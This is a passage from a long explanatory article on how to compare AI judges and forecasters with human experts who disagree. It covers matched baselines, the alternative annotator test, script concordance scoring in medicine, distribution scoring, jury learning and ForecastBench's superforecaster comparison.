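In the last two rows, the AI is ahead of the people in the raw comparison but behind them in the matched one. The matched gap favoured people in all nine comparisons, counting each criterion and programming language separately, by 0.03 to 0.30. The pairwise gap also favoured people every time, although its 95 percent confidence interval for readability included zero.

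The matched comparison still isn't perfectly even, because the AI is compared with the median of the whole panel, while each held-out person is compared with the median of one fewer rater, which is slightly less stable. On a panel of three, that median comes from only two people, which is why the matched baseline for summaries, 0.84, is barely above the ordinary agreement of 0.81. He and colleagues say the method needs at least four raters to work well, which would rule out the typical medical panel of three.

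Newer AI systems did not do consistently better. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two systems that combine several AI agents or judging strategies to produce a rating. Each agreed with the pooled label more closely than the original AI did in at most four of the nine comparisons. The three single models used prompts that the original researchers had written for older models, so better prompts might have helped.

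All of the raters judged software, and the nine who rated readability were computer science students, so the size of the gaps may be quite different for doctors or lawyers. But the raw comparison would be unfair in the same way with a panel of cardiologists.

### Why an AI can seem best on the most contested items

An AI often appears strongest on the items that people dispute most. He and colleagues separately analyzed the 200 commit messages whose six ratings of "why" differed by at least two points. People's agreement with each other was 0.40, and GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63. But a held-out person's agreement with the pooled label was 0.57, which reduced GPT-4's lead to a statistically insignificant 0.06.

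GPT-4-turbo's lead over the human baseline did not shrink for the content of code summaries. When all three people gave different ratings, the matched human baseline was about zero, while GPT-4-turbo scored 0.45 on Java code and 0.41 on Python code. A reader might conclude from these scores that the AI judges difficult summaries better than people do.

A selection effect can produce the same result. Suppose that two equally skilled doctors answer yes-or-no questions, and an evaluator keeps only the cases on which they disagree. The two doctors agree with each other on none of these cases. A third doctor must agree with one of them every time, and so agrees with each of them half the time on average. The third doctor seems much better than the other two only because the third doctor's answers weren't used to choose the cases, and an AI has the same advantage.

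He and colleagues used two controls to expose this effect. In the first, which they call the constant-quality null, they held out one rater, used the other raters to choose the contested items, and then scored the held-out rater as if that person were the AI. On the content of summaries, the held-out rater had a lead of 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries, against the same two raters, was 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python. Since an ordinary rater can get a lead at least as large, GPT-4-turbo's lead is no evidence that it judges contested summaries better than people do.

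The second control splits the six people who rated each commit message into two groups of three. The first group determines which messages are contested, and the second provides both the human baseline and the pooled label. Averaged over all 20 ways of choosing the first group, GPT-4's lead on "why" was 0.03. Even this may slightly overstate the lead, because GPT-4 was compared with the median of three people, while each held-out person was compared with the median of two.

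Splitting the panel requires at least six raters, while the first control works with three. He and colleagues recommend reporting contested items separately and keeping human review for them. That is sensible if a mistake would do serious harm, but their results don't show that the AI is worse than people on those items.

### The alternative annotator test

A gap doesn't tell an evaluator whether an AI is good enough to use. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no result. It is meant for researchers who want to replace people who label or rate data, and it has six steps:

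1. At least three people and the AI label the same items. Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough.
2. The evaluator leaves out one person. For each item, the evaluator calculates how well the AI matches the remaining people and how well the left-out person does. For categories, the score is the share of the others who gave the same answer.
3. The evaluator counts the share of items on which the AI scored at least as well as the left-out person (ρ_AI), and the share on which the person scored at least as well as the AI (ρ_person). Ties count towards both.
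4. A statistical test determines whether the data support ρ_AI > ρ_person − ε, where ε is a tolerance that the evaluator has chosen in advance.
5. The evaluator repeats steps 2 to 4 for every person and corrects for the number of tests.
6. The AI passes if it "wins" against at least half of the people.

The tolerance, ε, has a large effect on the result. Suppose that a doctor and an AI tie on 70 of 100 files, the doctor does better on 18 and the AI on 12. Then ρ_AI is 0.82 and ρ_person is 0.88. With a tolerance of 0.2, the AI wins (p ≈ 0.006), even though the doctor did better on more files. With a tolerance of 0.1, the evidence is too weak for the AI to win. Passing therefore shows that the AI is not much worse than most of the people at matching the rest of the panel, where ε sets how much worse it is allowed to be.

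Calderon and colleagues suggest a tolerance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers such as students, and 0.1 for untrained people recruited online. They set it highest for experts because an AI saves more money when it replaces one. This makes sense for labelling research data, but it gives the AI the most leeway in the jobs where mistakes may do the most harm. They accept other values if the evaluator can justify them, and mention the consequences of mistakes as one consideration. A hospital could reasonably choose a tolerance close to zero and collect more files to compensate.

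The researchers tried the method on ten data sets with six models from 2024. After they tried several ways of prompting, at least one model passed on nine of the ten. The results depended on the tolerance. With a tolerance below 0.05, every model they examined failed on all but one data set, and with a tolerance above 0.3, nearly every model passed on nearly every data set. Results also varied within a data set of expert ratings of emotional support for young LGBT people. Every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the ten questions. Those four often required more emotional or contextual understanding.

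Calderon and colleagues prove that an AI gets the best possible score on this test by always giving the panel's majority answer. In the ten-specialist case, an AI that recommends admission ties with the six specialists who agree with it and beats the other four. An AI that recommends observation would lose to those six even if observation were the right choice.

The test can also favor an AI whose answers hardly depend on the items. In one data set, people rated whether summaries were consistent with the original article, and 89 percent of the majority ratings were 5. An AI that always answered 5 would pass because of the many ties. Mistral-v3, a small model that gave mostly 5s, did much better on this question than stronger models. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rarer answers.

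A developer could make the test easier by choosing weak raters, so Calderon and colleagues want evaluators to report who the raters were and how well they agreed. If only one expert is available, an evaluator can test whether the AI matches that expert better than less qualified people do. How easy that test is to pass depends heavily on how unqualified those people are.

The method also works when the right answers are known. The evaluator compares everyone with those answers and sets the tolerance to zero. For example, an AI might score 70 on an exam where three people score 80, 80 and 20. It beats the human average of 60 but fails the test because it beats only one of the three people.

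### When several ratings are defensible

Both methods use data in which each person had to choose one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which a rater could reasonably give more than one answer, a condition it calls rating indeterminacy. It distinguishes a "forced choice" of one answer from a "response set", which contains every answer the rater finds acceptable.

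Suppose that nine of the ten specialists think admission and observation are equally acceptable. When forced to choose, six pick admission and three pick observation, perhaps from habit. One AI shares their view but tends to pick observation, so it matches only three of the ten. A second AI thinks only admission is acceptable, and matches six. The second AI scores higher, although the first agrees with nine of the specialists. The votes would look the same if the six thought observation was dangerous, so an evaluator can't tell from forced choices which is the case.

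*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial models on 11 tasks that involved rating the output of other AI systems. The researchers used different measures of agreement to select the best model, then checked how well it did at practical jobs, such as deciding which outputs to block. Models selected by the usual forced-choice measures performed as much as 31 percent worse than those selected using response sets.

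The models handled forced choices very differently. On one task, rating the fluency of summaries, the estimated probability that a model that chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models.

The human side of the experiment is less certain because the existing data contained only people's forced choices. The researchers had to assume how often people would also have accepted another answer, and they varied this assumption over the range they had estimated for the AI models. The results show that forced choices can lead an evaluator to pick the wrong model, but the 31 percent figure may not apply to real panels.

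Guerdan and colleagues recommend telling raters what to do when several answers seem right, for example by giving them a clearly defined "tie" or "maybe" option. Otherwise, evaluators can ask raters for every answer they would accept. Evaluators who already have a large set of forced choices can collect both a forced choice and all acceptable answers on about 100 items, which recovered most of the benefit in the experiments. For the ten specialists, it would be enough to add the question "Which of the other options would also be acceptable?"

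### Whether human agreement limits an AI's score

An AI can agree with people more than they agree with each other, especially when the people's labels are noisy. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed this with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, although machine learning researchers often claim it is impossible. They also cite earlier work by Boguslav and Cohen, who found it in many real systems.

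In the ten-specialist case, two specialists give the same answer 40 percent of the time, but an AI that says "admit" matches a random specialist 60 percent of the time. No AI could do better, because the highest possible match rate with an individual specialist is the share who give the most common answer, which here is "admit". When the AI is compared with the pooled label instead, the highest possible match rate is 100 percent.

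Researchers who use a different ceiling may reach a different verdict on the same AI. *Evaluation of taxonomic and neural embedding methods for calculating semantic similarity* (2022) describes a system whose ratings of how similar words are in meaning had a correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings. That was well above the 0.67 between pairs of people, but slightly below the 0.78 between individuals and the group average. The paper recommends measuring how well the averages of separate groups agree with each other, which removes much of the individual noise from the ceiling. *LLMs instead of Human Judges* (2024) uses an individual's average agreement with the pooled answers to estimate the ceiling, and acknowledges that a model may exceed this estimate.

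An AI that agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other may be more accurate than they are. Suppose again that doctors each have an independent 80 percent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, so that pairs of them agree 68 percent of the time. If the AI's errors are also independent, it can agree with a doctor more than 68 percent of the time only if it is right more often than the doctor. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) develops this kind of argument into a test for cases where nobody knows the right answers. The test calculates the highest accuracy the average person could have, given how much people agree, and the lowest accuracy the AI could have. If the AI's minimum is above the average person's maximum, the AI is more accurate than the average person. On two language tasks, the test identified some models that may have been.

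The argument depends on assumptions about how errors are related, and shared mistakes can undermine it. Take the earlier example in which doctors are right about 80 percent of straightforward files but only 30 percent of the one file in five that their textbook explains badly. On yes-or-no questions, two of these doctors agree 66 percent of the time. Two AI systems could both beat that figure:

| AI | Right | Agrees with a random doctor |
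|---|---|---|
| Always gives the doctors' most common answer | 80% | 78% |
| Always gives the right answer | 100% | 70% |

If doctors all learned the same mistake from a textbook, an AI that repeats it will agree with them more often than an AI that answers correctly. An evaluator who chose the AI with the higher agreement score would choose the wrong one, and could not detect the error from the doctors' answers.

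A high score may also come from a flaw in the evaluation. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) warns that a system which beats a reasonable simulation of a person may have learned noise in the data set. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) divides the people who labelled each item into two groups, calculates the ceiling from one group and scores the AI against the other. If the AI beats the ceiling by more than the margin of error, the researchers take this as a warning that the AI may have seen the test answers, the procedures may not match, or the ceiling may be too low. This rule is reasonable because nobody, not even a doctor who is always right, could beat a correctly calculated ceiling against those labels.

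He and colleagues offer a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), for comparing AI systems:

HCA = Σ w(R − A) / Σ w(R − H)

For each item, R is the average distance between random ratings and people's ratings, A is the distance between the AI's rating and people's, and H is the distance between people's ratings. The weight w is R − H, or zero if H is larger than R. A score of 0 means the AI is no closer to people than random ratings are, and a score of 1 means it is as close to people as they are to each other. The weights make contested items count for less. Half of the commit messages were contested on "why", but that half received only 17 percent of the weight.

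An AI can score above 1 just by giving answers near the middle of people's ratings. If three people rate an item 4, 4 and 3, their ratings differ from each other by 0.67 points on average. An AI that answers 4 differs from them by an average of only 0.33. If random ratings would differ from theirs by an average of 1.33 points, the AI scores (1.33 − 0.33) / (1.33 − 0.67), or 1.5, on this item.

On code readability, a multi-agent system called CodeVisionary scored 1.13, with a 95 percent interval from 1.02 to 1.28. The nine students who supplied the ratings agreed only weakly, and random ratings were almost as close to the students' ratings as those were to each other. CodeVisionary may have predicted the students' typical opinion better than most of the students did, which would be useful to someone who wants that opinion. Researchers could test whether it recognises readable code by timing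 programmers as they look for a bug in each piece.

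## Scoring methods that give credit to minority opinions

If an evaluator counts only the majority answer as correct, an AI that sides with the three specialists who would observe the patient scores 0, the same as an AI that recommends something no doctor would consider. Evaluators have four main ways to avoid this. They can give partial credit based on how many experts chose each answer, accept several answers as correct, ask the AI to predict how the experts will split, or score the AI separately against each school of thought.

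### Partial credit in script concordance tests

Medical schools use partial credit in script concordance tests, which examine how students interpret new information in cases that may divide experienced doctors. Each question gives a case, a hypothesis and a new fact. In an example from *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018), a 63-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with weakness on her left side. The student is considering a stroke, then learns that the patient uses a vaginal oestrogen cream daily. The student rates how this fact affects the hypothesis, from −2 (a stroke is now almost impossible) through 0 (no change) to +2 (a stroke is now almost certain).

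A panel of experts answers the same questions, and their votes set the credit for each answer. *A digital recipe for enhancing clinical reasoning* gives the usual formula:

credit = number of experts who chose the answer / number who chose the most common answer

The formula also works for the choice that the ten specialists faced. The table compares it with majority scoring and with a rule that accepts any answer at least three specialists gave:

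| Scoring method | Admit (6 votes) | Observe (3) | Discharge (1) | Average specialist | Random guesser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Partial credit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Any answer with three votes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The 0.77 is slightly inflated because each specialist's own vote helps set the credit. If the evaluator holds out each specialist in turn, as for a matched human baseline, the average falls to 0.70. Real experts also fall well short of full marks. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009), specialists averaged 76.7 out of 100, residents (doctors in specialist training) 71.2 and medical students 51.6.

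Partial credit reduces the penalty for siding with a minority, but the most common answer still scores highest, so a developer who trained an AI to maximise its score would be training it to predict the majority. Partial credit also helps random guessers, cutting the average specialist's lead over them from 27 points with majority scoring to 21.

### The dispute over what these tests measure

In *Script Concordance Tests*, Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) explain the usual reasoning behind the tests, which is that close agreement with the panel indicates the best use of the information. In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) reviewed the published tests, reanalysed the scores from one of them and concluded that they could not recommend this way of scoring.

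One of their objections is that the scoring key contains logical inconsistencies. Suppose five of ten experts answer −1 ("less likely"), four answer +1 ("more likely") and one answers 0 ("no change"). A student who answers +1 gets 0.8, and a student who answers 0 gets 0.2. But if the new fact does make the diagnosis less likely, 0 is closer to the truth than +1. Lineberry and colleagues also found that studies of the tests' reliability had generally ignored how much scores would change with a different panel, or if the same people retook the test.

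The most damaging finding of the reanalysis was that the scoring rewards people for avoiding extreme answers. Examinees could have raised their scores drastically by never choosing −2 or +2, and someone who answered 0 to every question would have beaten most of them. This is partly because, whether most experts choose +1 or −1, a few will often choose 0, so that answer earns some credit. An answer of +2 seldom earns any unless the panel leans strongly positive.

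Lubarsky and colleagues replied that the reanalysis covered a single test with an eight-member panel, whereas earlier research had found that high-stakes tests need at least 15 members. They repeated the exercise on three tests with larger panels:

| Test | Average examinee | Always answers 0 | Guesses at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 59.3 | 52.2 | 35.8 |
| Neurology | 67.9 | 53.2 | 35.9 |
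| General surgery | 68.1 | 51.7 | 42.6 |

With these panels, always answering 0 no longer beat the average examinee. But on the radiation oncology test, this strategy still scored as well as the average medical student, even though it requires no medical knowledge. Real examinees showed no sign of using it.

Test developers can make the trick less effective by removing questions whose most common answer is 0. Assuming examinees must score within two standard deviations of the mean to pass, the trick stopped working on the radiation oncology test once such questions made up less than about 7 percent of the total. But the test can then hardly check whether a doctor recognises irrelevant information. Custers (2018), in *The script concordance test*, adds that students would soon learn to avoid 0 instead. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* reports that Lineberry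 and colleagues favour a three-point scale, but Lubarsky and colleagues found that random guessers scored 8 to 15 points higher on a three-point scale than on a five-point one.

The main evidence for the tests is that scores rise with experience. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, general practitioners averaged 70.4 and students 64.9. Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, asked 209 students to explain their answers. More than 99 percent of credited answers came with reasoning that matched the panel's, so few of these students seem to have earned credit by luck.

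Both results show that people who score well think like the panel, but not that they think correctly. Custers calls the scoring a mild version of the fallacy that whatever most people believe is true. *Pain Management in Older Adults* describes its scores as agreement with the pooled opinion of 13 geriatricians rather than with an external standard.

### How language models did

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues gave script concordance tests to ten language models in a study that *NEJM AI* published in 2025. They assembled 750 questions from ten sets, nine of them previously unreleased, which covered several specialties and countries. Each set had its own expert panel. For comparison, the researchers had the answers of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians, who are fully trained doctors. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason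 as Well as Attending Physicians?* lists five of the models' scores:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The models matched or beat students on several of the tests but scored below senior residents and attending physicians. The lowest scores are poor even compared with guessing, since always answering 0 earned about 52 on each of Lubarsky and colleagues' three tests. The comparison is rough because those were different tests.

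The models were especially prone to choosing −2 and +2 too often and to reacting to facts that should have changed nothing. According to *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, in The Gateway, the university's student newspaper, about 30 percent of the questions contained such a fact, and the models treated it as significant around 90 percent of the time. If o3 did so as often as the others, these questions could account for up to 27 of the 32 points it lost, minus any partial credit.

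The University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) adds that some changes meant to improve AI reasoning made the overconfidence worse. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version of the study, reported that o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before it answers, scored 5 points lower than GPT-4o. But o3, which also reasons this way, later got the highest score, so the problem doesn't affect all such models equally.

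The objections to the scoring method apply here too. A model that tends to choose extreme answers will score lower than a doctor who avoids them, even if they know the same amount. Custers also points out that a new fact rarely leaves a diagnosis exactly as likely as before. If a fact makes a brain abscess slightly more likely, it makes a stroke slightly less likely. This could justify an answer of −1 where the panel chose 0, but not −2. Reporting how often the models chose each number on the red herrings would help to separate bad judgment from excessive precision.

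All of these models are now old. As of May 2026, the ARISE Network's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, a public ranking of medical AI systems, still listed its script concordance test as "coming soon".

Researchers don't always need a panel to test how an AI responds to new information. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence evolves*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) had the small open model Qwen3-8B estimate intensive-care patients' risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours, and changed the breathing measurements in a known direction. The model raised its estimate in at least 97 percent of cases when the measurements got worse, and did not change it when the new information was neutral. This seems to conflict with the red-herring result, possibly because an examiner's red herring usually looks relevant and is therefore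 harder to ignore.

The same model was too easily influenced by earlier estimates. When Zeng and Zhang changed the previous estimate in the prompt from 10 to 90 percent without changing the patient's data, the new estimate rose by an average of 26 percentage points. The model was also barely better than chance at predicting which patients would need a ventilator, so adjusting its estimates in the right direction after new measurements did not mean it predicted risk well.

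### Sets of acceptable answers

An evaluator who thinks that admission and observation are both good decisions can give full credit for either. This approach resembles the responsible-body rule that English courts apply to doctors. It also removes the AI's incentive to predict which of the two most experts would choose.

The evaluator needs a rule for which answers to include in the acceptable set. Requiring a minimum number of votes is simple, but the result then depends on who was on the panel. For example, if the minimum is three votes and 30 percent of all specialists favour observation, a random panel of ten will include enough of them only about 62 percent of the time. In the other 38 percent, an AI that recommends observation gets no credit.

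Experts can instead rate every option. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes NOHARM, a benchmark that uses 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor consulted a specialist. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, with an average of three ratings per action. These ratings allow several actions to count as good in the same case, and they distinguish dangerous actions from those that are only unhelpful. The 31 language models tested made recommendations with the potential for severe harm in up to 22.2 percent of cases.

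Rating every option takes far more of the experts' time than a single vote. Scoring against a set of acceptable answers also hides differences in their quality. An AI that always picks a barely acceptable option gets the same score as one that always picks the best, so evaluators may want a second score for quality within the set.

### Predicting how experts will split

In distribution scoring, the AI estimates what share of the experts will choose each answer, and the evaluator measures how far the estimate is from the actual split. Ying and colleagues recommend measures such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the Wasserstein distance. The KL divergence is

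KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

where p is the actual share for an answer and q is the predicted share. It is zero for a perfect prediction and grows quickly when the AI gives a small share to an answer that many experts chose. The Wasserstein distance takes the order of the answers into account. It multiplies the share of opinion that is in the wrong place by the number of steps it would have to move. If the AI wrongly moves 20 percent of the specialists from "admit" to "observe", the distance is 0.2, and if it moves them to "discharge", the distance is 0.4.

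| Predicted split (admit, observe, discharge) | KL divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 30, 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 50, 40, 10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 95, 4, 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 100, 0, 0 | Infinite | 0.50 |

An AI that predicts unanimous agreement gets an infinite KL divergence if even one expert dissents, so evaluators usually set a small minimum for every predicted share. They also have to allow for chance. If the whole profession splits 60-30-10, an AI that predicts this split exactly will still average a KL divergence of about 0.11 against random panels of ten, so a difference of a few hundredths on one case is not meaningful.

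The votes also don't show how sure each expert was. When Ying and colleagues let people rate answers on a scale from 1 to 100, about 58 percent of the ratings fell between 20 and 80. A 6-3-1 split could come from ten specialists who were all nearly undecided, or from two camps who each thought the other was making a serious mistake. Ying and colleagues suggest asking whether a model can explain why opinion forms separate clusters, which would help distinguish these cases.

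A good prediction of the split helps a hospital identify which decisions need a second opinion, but it doesn't show that the AI would make the right decision. An AI could predict 60-30-10 perfectly and then recommend discharge. The AI also shouldn't choose at random in proportion to the split, which would send one in ten such patients home. That policy would match a randomly chosen specialist 46 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), compared with 60 percent for always recommending admission. If observation is the right treatment, choosing at random this way would be wrong 70 percent of the time.

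Evaluators therefore need to ask separately how specialists would split and what should happen to the patient. They can score the first answer against the panel, but for the second they need to check outcomes or use another standard of good care.

### Separate scores and chosen juries

Separate scores are most useful when experts disagree on principle. Suppose that six of the ten specialists care most about missed heart attacks and four about needless admissions. Two AI systems agree with each group on the following percentages of files:

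| AI | First group | Second group | Average by headcount | Equal weight for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 35 | 62 | 57.5 |
| Y | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

X scores higher if every specialist has equal weight, but Y scores higher if the two groups have equal weight. Reporting a single score would hide this choice of weighting, whereas reporting two would let the hospital make it. The hospital could also require a minimum score from each group, which would favour Y.

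The evaluator should identify the schools of thought before seeing the answers, for example by asking experts what they try hardest to avoid, because even if ten doctors answered at random, someone could sort them afterwards into groups that seemed to agree. The evaluator could also group experts by background, since people of different ages or ethnicities sometimes rate the safety of AI responses differently.

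Jury learning, which Gordon, Patel and colleagues introduced in *Jury Learning* (2022), lets the evaluator decide how much each group counts. It starts with a data set labelled by people from different groups, and has three main steps:

1. The evaluator chooses how many seats on a jury go to people with particular characteristics.
2. A model of each person in the data set predicts how that person would label a new item. The system repeatedly draws jurors at random to fill the seats and averages their predicted labels.
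3. The median of those averages becomes the jury's verdict. The system also displays the range of possible outcomes.

How jury seats are allocated can decide whether a response passes. Suppose psychiatrists who insist on an AI disclaimer would rate a chatbot's response 2 out of 5, others would rate it 4, and the pass mark is 3. If four of the twelve jurors are from the stricter group, the average is 3.33 and the response passes. If eight are, the average drops to 2.67 and it fails.

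An ordinary majority vote also gives groups different amounts of influence, depending on who labeled the data. Jury learning requires the evaluator to state each group's share of the jury, and anyone who objects can try other shares. But a developer could also try several juries and report the one that makes its product look best, so the composition should be fixed in advance. The jurors are also simulated. If the data contain few labels from a particular psychiatrist, the model must infer that person's views from the answers of similar people, and may miss the unusual opinions that the method is meant to preserve.

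Later researchers have extended the idea from classifying content to evaluating AI systems. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues propose "jury-pluralistic" benchmarks, which model different people's ratings and combine them by a stated rule. Ying and colleagues also propose testing whether a model can predict how people with particular views would answer, such as a utilitarian faced with a moral question. MedHELM, a set of medical tests, also uses a "jury", but its jurors are language models that apply experts' criteria and don't represent particular people.

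### When a lone dissent deserves credit

One specialist in ten would send the patient home. Partial-credit scoring gives that answer 0.17, whether the specialist noticed something important or selected the wrong option by mistake.

Lone dissents are often mistakes. Suppose ten specialists would agree on all of 1,000 files if none of them slipped, but each has a 5 percent chance of slipping on any file. On about 315 of the files, exactly one specialist will slip and appear to dissent. Suppose that on another 30 files, one specialist correctly notices something the other nine missed. Only about 9 percent of the lone dissents are then correct, and an evaluator who gave them all full credit would mostly reward errors.

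Ignoring them also has a drawback, because the profession has the most to learn from those 30 files. An AI that noticed what the one specialist noticed would lose points for being better than the other nine. Custers also asks whether an examiner can fairly deny students credit for an answer that some experts gave. That might be justified if those experts were demonstrably wrong, but script concordance tests use questions that have no established correct answer.

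A simple first check is to give the dissenter the same file again some weeks later, without the earlier answer. If slips are independent, about 16 of the 315 would recur, along with 28 or 29 of the 30 informed answers, so nearly two-thirds of the repeated dissents would be informed. The real share would be lower, because a doctor with a lasting misconception will also repeat the same answer.

Stated reasons can expose a misconception. The evaluator can ask every expert for a reason when they vote, then show the dissenter's reason to the others anonymously, as in the Delphi method. If the reason rests on a misread blood result, the evaluator can discard the vote. Script concordance panels normally give no reasons, so a student who sides with the minority never learns why the answer lost marks. Reasons can also show that a disagreement is mostly about wording. In an example from Custers, one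 person thinks a diagnosis with a 10 percent chance is still possible, while the panel would call it ruled out, though they may agree about the patient.

Evaluators have to judge a dissenter's reason on its merits, and a panel that shares a mistake may reject a good one. A later track record helps if the evaluator looks specifically at the expert's dissents, because a doctor's overall accuracy mostly reflects cases on which everyone agreed. A doctor who dissented alone 40 times and was later proved right 12 times has a success rate of 30 percent, far better than the 9 percent in the example. That doctor was still wrong more often than right, so the record justifies a closer look at the file rather than automatic credit. Such records take years to build, and in a large group a few doctors will have good ones by luck.

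Some dissenters will give the same answer when asked again and support it with a reason that nobody can refute, but no later event could prove them right. The specialist who would discharge the patient may think a small risk of a heart attack is worth taking for a night at home. The patient should decide whether to take that risk, so an evaluator has good reason to accept discharge for patients who would choose it, even though only one specialist in ten recommended it.

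## Forecasting, where events settle the answers but not the comparison group

Forecasters disagree as much as doctors do, but events show who was right, so evaluators don't have to pool opinions to find the correct answer. They still have to choose whose forecasts to compare with the AI's. The same AI system can look better or worse than the best human forecasters depending on when the forecasters answered, whether they worked together and how the evaluator combined their answers.

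### The Brier score

Forecasters usually give probabilities, so evaluators need to measure how close a probability came to what happened. The most common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The table gives the scores for three forecasts that a government will fall:

| Forecast | If the government falls | If it survives |
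|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70 percent and reports 70 percent has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 100 percent to look decisive would raise it to 0.30.

Evaluators average the score over many questions, because luck affects the score on any single question too much. The average also depends on how hard the questions were. Someone who forecasts only whether the sun will rise will score close to zero, so raw scores aren't comparable between people who answered different questions.

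### How ForecastBench sets its human baseline

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasting with new questions every two weeks. Nobody knows the answers when the AI systems submit their forecasts, so the systems can't have memorised them.

Half of the questions in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) are "dataset questions", which a program generates from public statistics using a template. An example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10 percent. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting websites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally in the overall score.

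The human forecasts date from July 2024. The researchers recruited 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with a strong record on earlier geopolitical questions. Each person received 20 questions from a set of 200. At least three superforecasters answered each question, and on average eight did. The researchers scored each group's median forecast as if it came from a single forecaster. The superforecasters' median scored 0.096, the public's 0.121 and the best AI system, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122.

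Newer AI systems have answered newer questions, so the institute needed a way to compare them with people who never saw those questions. In October 2025 it introduced a "difficulty-adjusted" Brier score, which Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe in *How well can large language models predict the future?* For market questions, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's published data, reports that the superforecasters scored 0.0830 on 57 market questions that have since resolved, while the market scored 0.1003, giving the superforecasters an advantage of 0.0173. An AI that scored 0.055 on questions where the market scored 0.077 would have an advantage of 0.022 and rank above the superforecasters.

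This adjustment assumes that beating the market by a given amount takes the same skill in 2026 as it did in 2024. If markets have become more accurate, perhaps because some traders now use AI, the adjustment overrates the superforecasters. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from the scores of the forecasters who answered them. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters answered none of the same questions, so the statistical model could compare them only through other AI systems that had taken part in between.

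### The July 2026 claim of parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were "statistically indistinguishable from superforecaster-level accuracy". It gave a one-sided p-value for each:

| Developer | p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI (two submissions) | 0.16 and 0.15 |
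| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no identified AI system had done before. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and 17 submissions ranked above them by July on a preliminary leaderboard that includes only dataset questions. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because dataset questions favour machines that can look up a lot of data quickly.

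These p-values are weaker evidence of equality than they may seem. A value of 0.14 means that if DeepMind's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in seven. A test with few questions would produce similar values even for an AI that was clearly worse. To show the two are equally good, an evaluator would need enough questions to rule out any gap larger than a margin set in advance. The institute says that the confidence intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

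### Objections to the human side of the comparison

The most detailed criticism came from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments, charities and businesses. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but readers can check its objections against the published method.

In *Not So Fast*, published later that month, Good Judgment objected that the institute was comparing improving AI systems with "a frozen human baseline" from 2024. The institute had listed this as a caveat and said the comparison becomes less reliable over time. Forecasters have also changed how they work. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and is presumably well placed to notice this.

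Even a modest improvement among the forecasters would matter. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best AI systems were improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year. If superforecasters with AI tools had improved half as fast, they would have been 0.016 points better in July 2026, when the institute announced parity, than in July 2024. This is most of the 0.020-point gap between them and the best AI in October 2025.

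An old baseline can also appear to change when it hasn't. ForecastBench publishes its scores on an index from 0 to 100, where higher is better and always answering 50 percent earns 50. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although nobody had collected new forecasts from them. Dominus traced the fall to the way the institute rescales everyone's scores as the pool of questions becomes harder.

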